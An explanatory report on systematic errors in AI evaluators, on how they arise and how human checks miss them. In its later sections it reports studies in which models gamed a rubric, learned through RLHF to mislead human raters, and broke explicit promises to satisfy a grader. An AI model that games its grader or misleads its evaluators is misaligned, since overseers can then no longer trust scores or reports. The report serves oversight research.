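# Finding systematic errors in AI evaluators when people cannot check the work unaided

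## What an AI evaluator is and what makes its errors systematic

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges the work of another model or a person. Most evaluators are large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from text to read and write it. Researchers call this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge" or call the evaluator an "autograder". The evaluator receives a piece of work, often with a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached), and returns a verdict, such as a score, a pass or fail, a preference for one of two answers, or a flag on something suspicious. Some of its errors are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same kind of case. These errors are troublesome because they do not average out over many verdicts.

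### What evaluators do, and why people hand the work over

Much of AI evaluators' work is grading benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, asks models to change real open-source software and estimates whether the project's maintainers would accept the result. Ordinary tests check whether the code runs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an LLM grades code quality by scoring the change against a criterion written in plain language, and the solution passes if the score reaches a threshold. Some criteria are "blocking", which means a solution that fails one scores zero overall. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria per task than its predecessor, and one wrong verdict on any of them can give a good solution a score of zero.

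Evaluators also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical score for each, and is adjusted to favour the kinds of answers that scored higher. Because no program can check medical or legal advice as it would a sum, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to decide whether an answer met each criterion in its rubric. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, combines an LLM judge's scores with rule-based checks in a nine-to-one ratio.

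Other evaluators review work before people rely on it. While Cognition was preparing its new benchmark, an auditing agent found a security flaw in the original open-source code. Staff confirmed the flaw and told the maintainers. Journals and funders are trying out LLMs at several stages of peer review. Monitors read the record of an AI agent's actions and flag steps that look wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) lists such monitoring among the jobs that AI agents take on early when a laboratory automates its safety research.

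The number of verdicts needed is one reason to delegate grading to an AI. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 96,000 medical answers takes about 14 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. With between 11 and 12 criteria per answer, the job involves roughly 1.1 million judgements. Their cheapest strong verifiers cost less than a dollar per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for the most expensive reference model.

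People are far slower than AI evaluators. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers at 7.3 minutes per comparison of two answers, and 10.4 minutes when the answers were close in quality. Their full test has 650 questions with 15 pairs of answers each, so one person would need 30 to 42 working weeks to go through it once. RAND, an American research institute, calls costly human grading a common bottleneck in evaluating open-ended work.

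People may also be unable to check work because it is too difficult to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision fails when an agent works outside the reviewer's expertise or too fast to follow. Bowkis and colleagues go further and describe hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people judge with systematic errors. Their example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about the behaviour of a future model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose a testbed for automated research partly because it has an objective benchmark for success.

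If volume and cost were the only obstacles to checking, a laboratory could pay experts to examine a small sample properly and infer the rest. This doesn't work on a hard-to-supervise task, because the items in the sample are as hard to judge as the others.

### Random and systematic error

Measuring an evaluator's errors requires an answer key, a set of items whose correct verdicts come from a source more reliable than the evaluator. Such a key can be hard to find. Plesner and colleagues used three leading models as references and warn that agreement with them does not prove correctness. Human labels also need care. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of only 63% and 66% between human annotators on two widely used preference datasets.

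Once a key exists, two rates describe an evaluator. Its detection rate is the share of faulty items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Take 1,000 answers, 200 of them faulty. An evaluator that flags 150 of the faulty answers and 40 of the 800 sound ones has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A single error rate can make a useless evaluator look good. If 5% of answers are faulty, an evaluator that accepts everything is wrong only 5% of the time but detects no faults. Labels in the literature can also mislead. Lu and colleagues call it a "false positive" when a grader rewards a wrong solution, which is a missed fault here, and a "false negative" when it penalises a correct one, which is a false alarm here.

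Neither rate shows where the errors fall. Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 answers, 1,000 from each of ten models, and gets 500 wrong. If the errors are random, it misgrades about one answer in twenty for every model. A model that is right 80% of the time loses four points from correct answers marked wrong, gains one from wrong answers marked correct, and scores about 77%. A model that is right 60% of the time scores about 59%. Chance typically moves each score by less than a point, so only nearly tied models are at risk of being ranked in the wrong order.

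Now suppose the 500 errors are all long, confident, wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and that the weaker model wrote 300 of them. The weaker model's score rises from 60% to 90%. The other nine models share the remaining 200 errors, about 22 each, which raises the stronger model's score from 80% to about 82%. The weaker model now leads by about eight points, even though the evaluator's error rate is still 5%.

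Grading more answers cures random error only. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, and then had the same five models score every answer from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge picked from the five, the variance of a model's benchmark score is

(Q + G + R) / n + J

where Q is the variation between questions, G the variation between repeated answers to one question, R the leftover noise, n the number of questions, and J the variation between judges. For the smallest of the five models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the first part comes to 0.04 and J to 0.95. A hundred times as many questions would shrink the first part to 0.0004 and leave J untouched.

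When a single judge scored everything, the top-ranked model differed from the five-judge panel's choice in 51% of resampled runs. On a benchmark of mental-health conversations with more specific criteria, the figure was 20%. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the panel is only a point of comparison. An error that all five judges share is also in the panel's average, so comparing a judge with the panel won't reveal it.

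Running the same evaluator again helps even less. In *Rubricon* (2026), one LLM verifier gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Such consistency is desirable in a measuring instrument, but it means that a second run would mostly repeat the first run's mistakes.

Some systematic errors, such as equal leniency toward every model, don't change how the models rank. The AI judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than human graders. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, found that its judge erred mostly by accepting answers that people rejected, and treats this as the preferable direction of error for ranking models. Leniency is sure to preserve the ranking only if it is equal across models, which an average cannot establish. Even equal leniency does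 harm when an answer must meet a fixed standard, such as being safe to act on.

An uneven error distorts scores, and in training it also teaches the model to produce whatever the evaluator overrates. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) built tasks whose evidence could not support the answer the question asked for. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents it supplied reported no prevention trials. The LLM that wrote the rubric treated the missing evidence as a probability of zero. An answer of "0.0%", which another model had written to exploit the rubric, scored 100 out of 100, while the honest reply that the documents support no figure scored 36. Training on scores like these would push a model towards confidently answering zero when evidence is missing.

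The damage an evaluator's errors will do is hard to predict from its overall error rate. Plesner and colleagues trained the same small model under different verifiers and tested it on medical questions. The model scored 0.46 when trained under one verifier and 0.37 under another that agreed more closely with the reference judges. Accuracy still mattered, because very weak verifiers could do real harm. The kind of error each verifier made may explain the gap, but this is a guess, because Plesner and colleagues did not trace which errors led to which outcome.

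*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that with a rubric built on an exam's official answers, the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, and long answers gained no advantage. Without the rubric, scores were inflated and the judges disagreed more. Exams have official answers because someone has already done the hard judging, which nobody has done for hard-to-supervise tasks.

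### Why a spot check misses the problem

The natural safeguard is to have a person check a sample, but this can understate the error rate if the person misses wrong verdicts. In a random sample of 100 of the 10,000 verdicts above, about 5 will be wrong. A reviewer who recognises every wrong verdict reports an error rate of 5%, while a reviewer who recognises one in five finds about 1 and reports 1%. The second reviewer finds no errors in 37% of such checks.

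Checking a larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more reliable. If the evaluator is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 20% of its errors, 1,000 verdicts will contain about 50 errors, and the reviewer will find about 10. That gives an estimated error rate of 1%, with the usual margin of error running from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, far below the true 5%. Dividing the estimate by the catch rate would correct it, but a spot check does not measure the catch rate.

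The one-in-five figure is an assumption for the arithmetic. Measured human catch rates vary with the task and the reviewer, and extra effort does not always raise them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people who spent about 20 minutes researching an AI model's answer online became more confident in it, even when it was wrong.

Plesner and colleagues asked two experts to review 50 verdicts by one of their reference models, and the experts found no errors. If experts catch every error, a clean sample of 50 makes a true error rate above about 6% unlikely. If they catch only one in five, a rate as high as 29% is still compatible with finding none. Plesner and colleagues say that the check does not establish perfect accuracy.

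### Checking an evaluator as a case of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI work that they cannot judge alone, usually with help from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make limited human attention go further in training. A 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues moved the emphasis to systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

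When work is too long or too hard for a person to check, checking an evaluator's verdict on it runs into the same problem. To find out whether the verdict "this proof is sound" is right, a reviewer has to settle whether the proof is sound. A flag that names a faulty line at least shows the reviewer where to look, but a bare acceptance does not, so wrongly accepted work is the harder kind of error to find.

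One response is to add another AI model as a "judge of judges". Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey this idea in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* and remark that the verdicts of LLM judges are rarely checked except by comparison with human labels. The second model has weaknesses too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that AI agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models from different companies often err on the same items.

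Researchers have proposed more structured methods, such as debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no known documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

Much of this literature assumes a "trusted" judge, human or machine. Here, a trusted evaluator is one that people believe to be honest and competent. Its verdicts can be wrong even when that belief is well founded. Bowkis and colleagues base their whole argument on AI agents that are not secretly working against anyone, and still expect those agents to make systematic errors that reviewers miss. An honest evaluator that mistakes confidence for correctness will do so repeatedly, and looking for bad intent won't reveal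 the error.

This report first explains where such errors come from and how many of them unaided reviewers catch. It then covers test cases with known answers, followed by consistency tests and second evaluators for work that has no answer key. Next, it explains how to use AI help for reviewers and a limited number of human labels to estimate the error rate. Finally, it describes how these methods were used in a real investigation that depended on AI analysts, and discusses how to decide how far to rely on the evaluator.

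## Where an evaluator's systematic errors come from

Which verdicts to check depends on what causes the evaluator's errors. Some causes lie in the evaluator itself, which may reward good writing instead of sound content, change its verdict when only the presentation changes, reject correct work, or favour answers like its own. Others lie in the rubric or reference answer it uses. How people use the verdicts also matters, because keeping only the answers an evaluator accepts, or training a model on its scores, concentrates the errors it misses.

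### Good style and unchecked substance

In most human writing, polish and competence go together, so an evaluator that rewards polish will often be right. It makes errors on polished but unsound work, which LLMs can produce in large quantities.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate drafts a judgment on an unfamiliar case. The official examiners marked the three drafts out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the same drafts using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

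| Author of the draft | Total: examiners | Total: GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30): examiners | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Language (of 10): examiners | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o gave all three candidates comfortable passing marks. Its marks for language were close to the examiners' for the two better drafts, but its marks for law differed more from theirs. The models misapplied provisions and cited some that do not exist, and the judgment by Bielik, a small Polish model, was dated before the appeal it decided. Good style also influenced the examiners, who thought the drafts looked valid at first and found the faults on closer reading.

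GPT-4o overmarked the best draft by 51 points and the worst by 77, so subtracting a fixed amount from its marks would not correct them. Its totals span 5 points, while the examiners' span 29. Three drafts and one older judge are too few to tell how common this is, but bunched scores are a sign to look for. Anyone can check for them before reading any answers, by giving the evaluator a few pieces of work of plainly different quality and looking at the spread of its scores.

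In comparisons of two answers, a near-unanimous verdict where people are divided is a sign of systematic error. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a task in text before answering, with stories by other models. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the LLM judge preferred it 98.3% of the time. The same judge had agreed well with people in the setting where its developers first tested it, but that agreement did not carry over to this different kind of material.

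Disagreement with people is not always an evaluator error. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents on data-science reports, human users gave more weight to visual clarity, while the LLM judges gave more to statistical justification. The judges' priorities may be better for someone who needs the analysis to be right.

### Verdicts that change with the presentation

An evaluator that can tell good content from bad may still judge the same content differently when its form changes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several such biases in five judge models, on a scale where zero means no bias. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring text with headings and bullet points over plain prose. Bias from the order in which the judge read the answers was at most 0.04, although it is one of the best-known biases and reversing the order is a standard precaution.

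The effect of answer length varied by evaluator. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Anyone checking an evaluator therefore has to measure the direction of its length bias.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University. When the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases. The average reversal rate was 28.6% for list formatting and 7.9% for a narrative structure. Judges sometimes reverse their choice when they reread unchanged text, and a rewrite can slightly alter the content, so the difference between the two formats is more informative than either figure alone.

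An explanation attached to an answer can have a similar effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images, keeping the image, question and answer unchanged. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, so this error can occur even when nobody is trying to fool the evaluator.

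In scientific peer review, the same weakness could affect which papers journals publish. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording papers without changing the science raised AI reviewers' ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 for one model and 0.88 for another. A shift of about one point can determine whether a borderline paper is accepted, though it hardly matters for an excellent one. A *Science News* report, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), presents AI as a possible answer to the crisis in peer review that has problems of its own.

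The direct sign of this cause is that the evaluator's verdict changes when only the form of the work changes. Existing scores can also hint at it, if they follow a surface feature more closely than human scores do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of its text, compared with 0.44 for human ratings, perhaps because people distinguish a long answer from a wordy one.

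### Rejecting correct work

An evaluator can also find faults that do not exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run the code. Jin and Chen varied how much the prompt asked for beyond the verdict. These are GPT-4o's results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks:

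| The prompt asks for | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| Yes or no, an explanation and a corrected program | 73.2% | 0% |

People often ask a model for reasons to make it more careful. Here, doing so made the evaluator miss fewer bugs but also reject most of the correct programs. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, the fullest prompt eliminated nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 wrong acceptances but added 267 wrong rejections.

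The effect was smaller in other models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Mistral Small instead rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more buggy ones when the prompt asked for an explanation. All five models are older, so the rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. Still, changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so an error rate measured under one prompt does not apply to another.

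Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons evaluators gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half, the evaluator claimed a logic error, often without naming a case in which the program would fail. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

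A reviewer can check such reasons by asking which sentence of the task imposes the requirement, or which input makes the program fail, and then running the program on that input. If a high share of rejections have no answer to either question, that is the sign of this cause. Jin and Chen propose automating the check by running tests on both the original program and the model's "corrected" one to see whether the correction fixed anything.

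An evaluator can be harsh and still miss serious flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four LLMs review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews, with rates ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. When Hamroun put one serious flaw into each manuscript, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of the harsh reviews may have been fair, since published articles do contain real weaknesses. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for every article doesn't help an editor tell stronger articles from weaker ones.

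King and Worthington (2026) are much more favourable to AI reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, they found them better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both findings can hold, because a review may raise more useful points than a person's would and still end in an unreliable recommendation. Someone who reads only the recommendation then relies on the unreliable part of the review.

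### Favouring its own outputs

An evaluator is often the same model that wrote the answers it judges. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that LLMs judging news summaries favoured their own. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more.

A judge that often chooses its own answer does not necessarily show bias, because its answer may be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, and added a control. They measured how strongly the judge favoured its own answer when it was the worse of two, then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. If a judge favours its own bad answer 40% of the time and another model's bad answer 36% of the time, self-preference can explain only the four-point difference.

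Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. None remained on the news summaries, where the judges supported other models' inferior summaries more than their own. Some judges still showed a clear bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers on a multiple-choice test by 19 points more than other models' wrong answers.

Most of what earlier studies took for self-preference was an effect of problem difficulty. A model that cannot solve a problem also has trouble telling a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. This may be the more useful finding for someone planning a check, because an evaluator's verdicts need the most scrutiny on the items it fails to solve itself.

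The models in that study are now old, but newer ones lean towards their own answers too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the authors' names hidden. For each answer they calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

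On average, every judge placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The overall average difference was 1.22 places, and individual judges ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Self-preference is measured by how much higher a model ranks its own answer than other judges rank the same answer, so writing good answers does not in itself raise a model's score. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put it first, and its self-preference was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competing answers, but that was still 0.73 places higher than the other judges ranked it.

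Difficulty alone would not produce this pattern. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in position 4.5 on average, which is too high for a weak answer and too low for a strong one. Those errors would cancel out across the eight models, but all eight erred in the same direction.

It is still unclear whether this self-preference is an error, because the doctors have not finished their own blind review. A judge may be right about merits that the other seven undervalue. One likely cause is that a model judges answers by the same standard it uses to write them. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell by about 0.09 places.

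Another proposed explanation for self-preference is that a judge favours text that is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs with others that were equally predictable to it, and a clear self-preference remained on programming tasks.

Self-preference can also depend on the subject. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. The paper also cites earlier work in which the same model favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones. Finding little or no self-preference in one field is therefore weak evidence about another. A sign of self-preference is that a model ranks itself higher than judges from other companies rank it on the same answers.

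### A wrong rubric or reference answer

An evaluator can follow its instructions exactly and still be wrong because the instructions are wrong. For example, the ivermectin rubric in Qin and colleagues' study counted missing evidence as a probability of zero.

A wrong reference answer affects every model that attempts the question, and such errors account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose a test has 200 questions, ten of which have wrong reference answers, and no model happens to give any of those wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time will show about 86 failures, about 6 of which are correct answers marked wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will show about 14 failures, about 10 of which are correct answers marked wrong, so someone who studies its failures will mostly be studying errors in the answer key.

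When strong models from different developers give the same answer to a question and all fail it, or when weak models pass a question that strong ones fail, it is worth checking the reference answer before examining the models. A second evaluator using the same reference answer won't help, since it will probably return the same wrong verdict.

A checker can tell a bad rubric from a bad judge by changing one and keeping the other. If the errors disappear without the rubric, the rubric is the place to start repairs. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five scoring criteria for 100 of their questions, self-preference stayed almost the same, at 1.26 places, so the criteria were not causing it. Similarly, GPT-4o overmarked the Polish exam even though it had a correct legal analysis to work from.

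Apparent errors that may come from loose wording are harder to classify than plain mistakes. Some of the "invented" requirements that Jin and Chen counted may have been reasonable readings of a short task description. Rewriting the description more precisely and grading again would show how many were.

### When right answers are rare

How far people can trust an accepted answer depends on the evaluator and also on how many of the answers were right to begin with. Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

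| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

In general, if p is the share of right answers, a the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

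(1 − p)b / [(1 − p)b + pa]

The evaluator is identical in all three rows. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers will get the first row's results, but may then use it under the last row's conditions. This happens whenever a model makes many attempts at a hard problem and submits the first one the evaluator accepts. If only 2% of attempts are right, the evaluator can accept no more than about one in every thousand wrong answers if wrong answers are to stay within 5% of what it accepts.

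If the evaluator's errors were random, running it again on the answers it passed would help. Only two or three of the 49 wrong answers would pass again, along with 18 of the right ones, so the share of wrong answers among those that passed would drop from 72% to about 12%. If the errors are systematic, the same 49 wrong answers pass again and the share stays at 72%.

### Training against the evaluator

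Unlike picking the best-scoring answers, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. A wrong answer that the evaluator accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so training removes the errors that the evaluator catches and leaves the others, or makes them more common.

An invented example shows how quickly this can lower an evaluator's detection rate. Among 1,000 answers, 100 contain a miscalculation, which the evaluator always catches, and another 100 cite a source that does not support the claim, which it never catches. Its detection rate is 50%. After training, 10 answers contain a miscalculation and another 140 have a bad citation. The evaluator now flags 10 answers instead of 100, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But the number of faulty answers has only fallen from 200 to 150, and the detection rate has dropped to 7%, although the evaluator has not changed.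 A detection rate that a developer measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Participants typically had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models are old by today's standards and the participants were rushed, but the mechanism requires only that some wrong answers earn a reward.

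Training may also make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to test, because a model that aims at the grader's approval and a model that aims at the intended task behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish them. They took saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

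Early in the run, the copy that had read that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In 14 programming evaluations that used harmless differences in coding style, the model also tended to favor the grader over users and developers more at late stages, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations.

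The result concerns unfinished models with implanted beliefs, and it does not show how often a released model behaves this way. It does suggest that an evaluator's weaknesses could do more damage than trial and error alone would allow, because a model that has learned what its grader overrates could apply that knowledge to tasks that were not in its training. Bowkis and colleagues worry that honest agents doing automated safety research will make errors their reviewers miss. This concern is more pressing if the reviewers' verdicts are also used in training.

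### Signs to watch for during training and selection

The clearest warning is a training score that keeps rising while the score from a held-out evaluator does not. A held-out evaluator plays no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep. Early on, both scores should rise because the model is getting better. If the training score then goes from 75 to 85 while the held-out score stays at 70, the model is probably learning something that only the training evaluator rewards. Matching scores are weak reassurance, because two evaluators that share an error will both reward it. Giving the held-out evaluator a separately written rubric removes one source of shared error.

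Answers may also change in ways unrelated to the task. According to EconoTimes, the Microsoft and Yonsei researchers warn that systems trained against evaluators that favor long, formal or heavily structured answers may learn to produce them. Average length and the share of answers with lists are easy to record. If both climb while accuracy on questions with known answers stays level, presentation is a likely cause of any rise in the evaluator's scores.

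When one kind of fault disappears from those the evaluator flags but overall accuracy hardly improves, other kinds have probably taken its place. People should then check a sample of the accepted answers rather than the few that the evaluator still flags.

In selection, the figure to watch is the overall acceptance rate. The evaluator in the table accepts 5% of wrong answers, and when only 2% of answers are right, it accepts 6.8% of all answers. These two rates are so close that a developer can tell, without checking any of the accepted answers, that most of them are probably wrong.

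Some models write about the grader in their reasoning. A developer can search for this as useful evidence, though its absence is not useful evidence. In tests designed to bring out the behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of the o3 transcripts and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

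## What people catch when they check without help

Before a spot check begins, a developer can measure how many of the evaluator's wrong verdicts the reviewers recognise. The developer gives reviewers a mix of verdicts already known to be right or wrong, without telling them which are which, and has them judge each one under the conditions of the real check.

### Measuring the human check

The test measures the human catch rate, which is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers call wrong, and the reviewers' false-alarm rate, which is the share of right verdicts that they dispute. A single agreement figure does not show either rate. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act. A human reviewer agreed with the AI judge in all 50 sampled cases, so the catch rate is unknown.

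Accuracy has the same weakness. If an evaluator is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who accepts 90% of its right verdicts and catches 26% of its wrong ones is 74% accurate, slightly below the 75% of a reviewer who accepts everything. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws the same distinction for AI advice in general, arguing that people should rely on the advice when it is right and on themselves when it is wrong, and that a study has to measure the two separately.

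*EduPanel* (2026) tested this for an AI judge of teaching videos by mixing planted wrong scores with correct ones and asking experts how far they agreed with each. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the scores off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A catch rate therefore applies only to errors of about the size tested.

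False alarms can raise the estimated error rate above the true one even when reviewers miss most of the errors, so a high estimate doesn't show that the check was thorough. Suppose reviewers with these detection and false-alarm rates check 1,000 verdicts by an evaluator that is wrong 5% of the time. They will object to 22 of the 50 wrong verdicts and 95 of the 950 right ones. Those 117 objections suggest an error rate of nearly 12%, even though the reviewers missed 28 of the 50 real errors.

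The test also needs many wrong verdicts. A measured catch rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 wrong verdicts and about 10 with 100. Finding 100 by random sampling would require a more reliable source to judge some 2,000 items, so researchers usually insert wrong verdicts deliberately.

### Answering when they know, deferring when they don't

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, which made human checking look promising. Recchia and colleagues later reexamined the transcripts and found that people did best on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, when they sent the model no messages. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one.

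If questioning the model had exposed its errors, more questioning should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. Hard questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove this explanation. But the pattern was absent on a second test, where participants had little knowledge of their own and the stories were too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

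This strategy can produce good scores without any checking. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, a model gets 70% right, and whether the person knows an answer is unrelated to whether the model gets it right. Together they will be right 79% of the time, even though the person has not examined any arguments. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors on which the person already knew the answer. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, that share is zero and the pair scores the same as the model alone.

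Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could answer from memory. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who had first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

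The main experiment allowed more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions. For each one they:

1. estimated how likely each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always;
3. revised their estimate;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

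Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so accepting all of its answers would have been as accurate as doing 20 minutes of research.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's twelve wrong answers, but less so than in its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Still, a check that on average makes people surer of a wrong answer is worse than no check. Recchia and colleagues report that confidence in the wrong answers rose even in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every right answer.

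The participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4 and, when they found nothing, took this as support. A wrong answer can also contain many true statements, and confirming each one makes the conclusion seem more likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Lack of knowledge also contributed. One participant wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

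A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but deference would make scores cluster around the AI's own accuracy, and anyone running a check can look for that pattern.

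The models were old and the participants were not experts. Recchia and colleagues think the bias may be weaker when the reviewer finds the work easier to judge.

### Deferring with the answer in view

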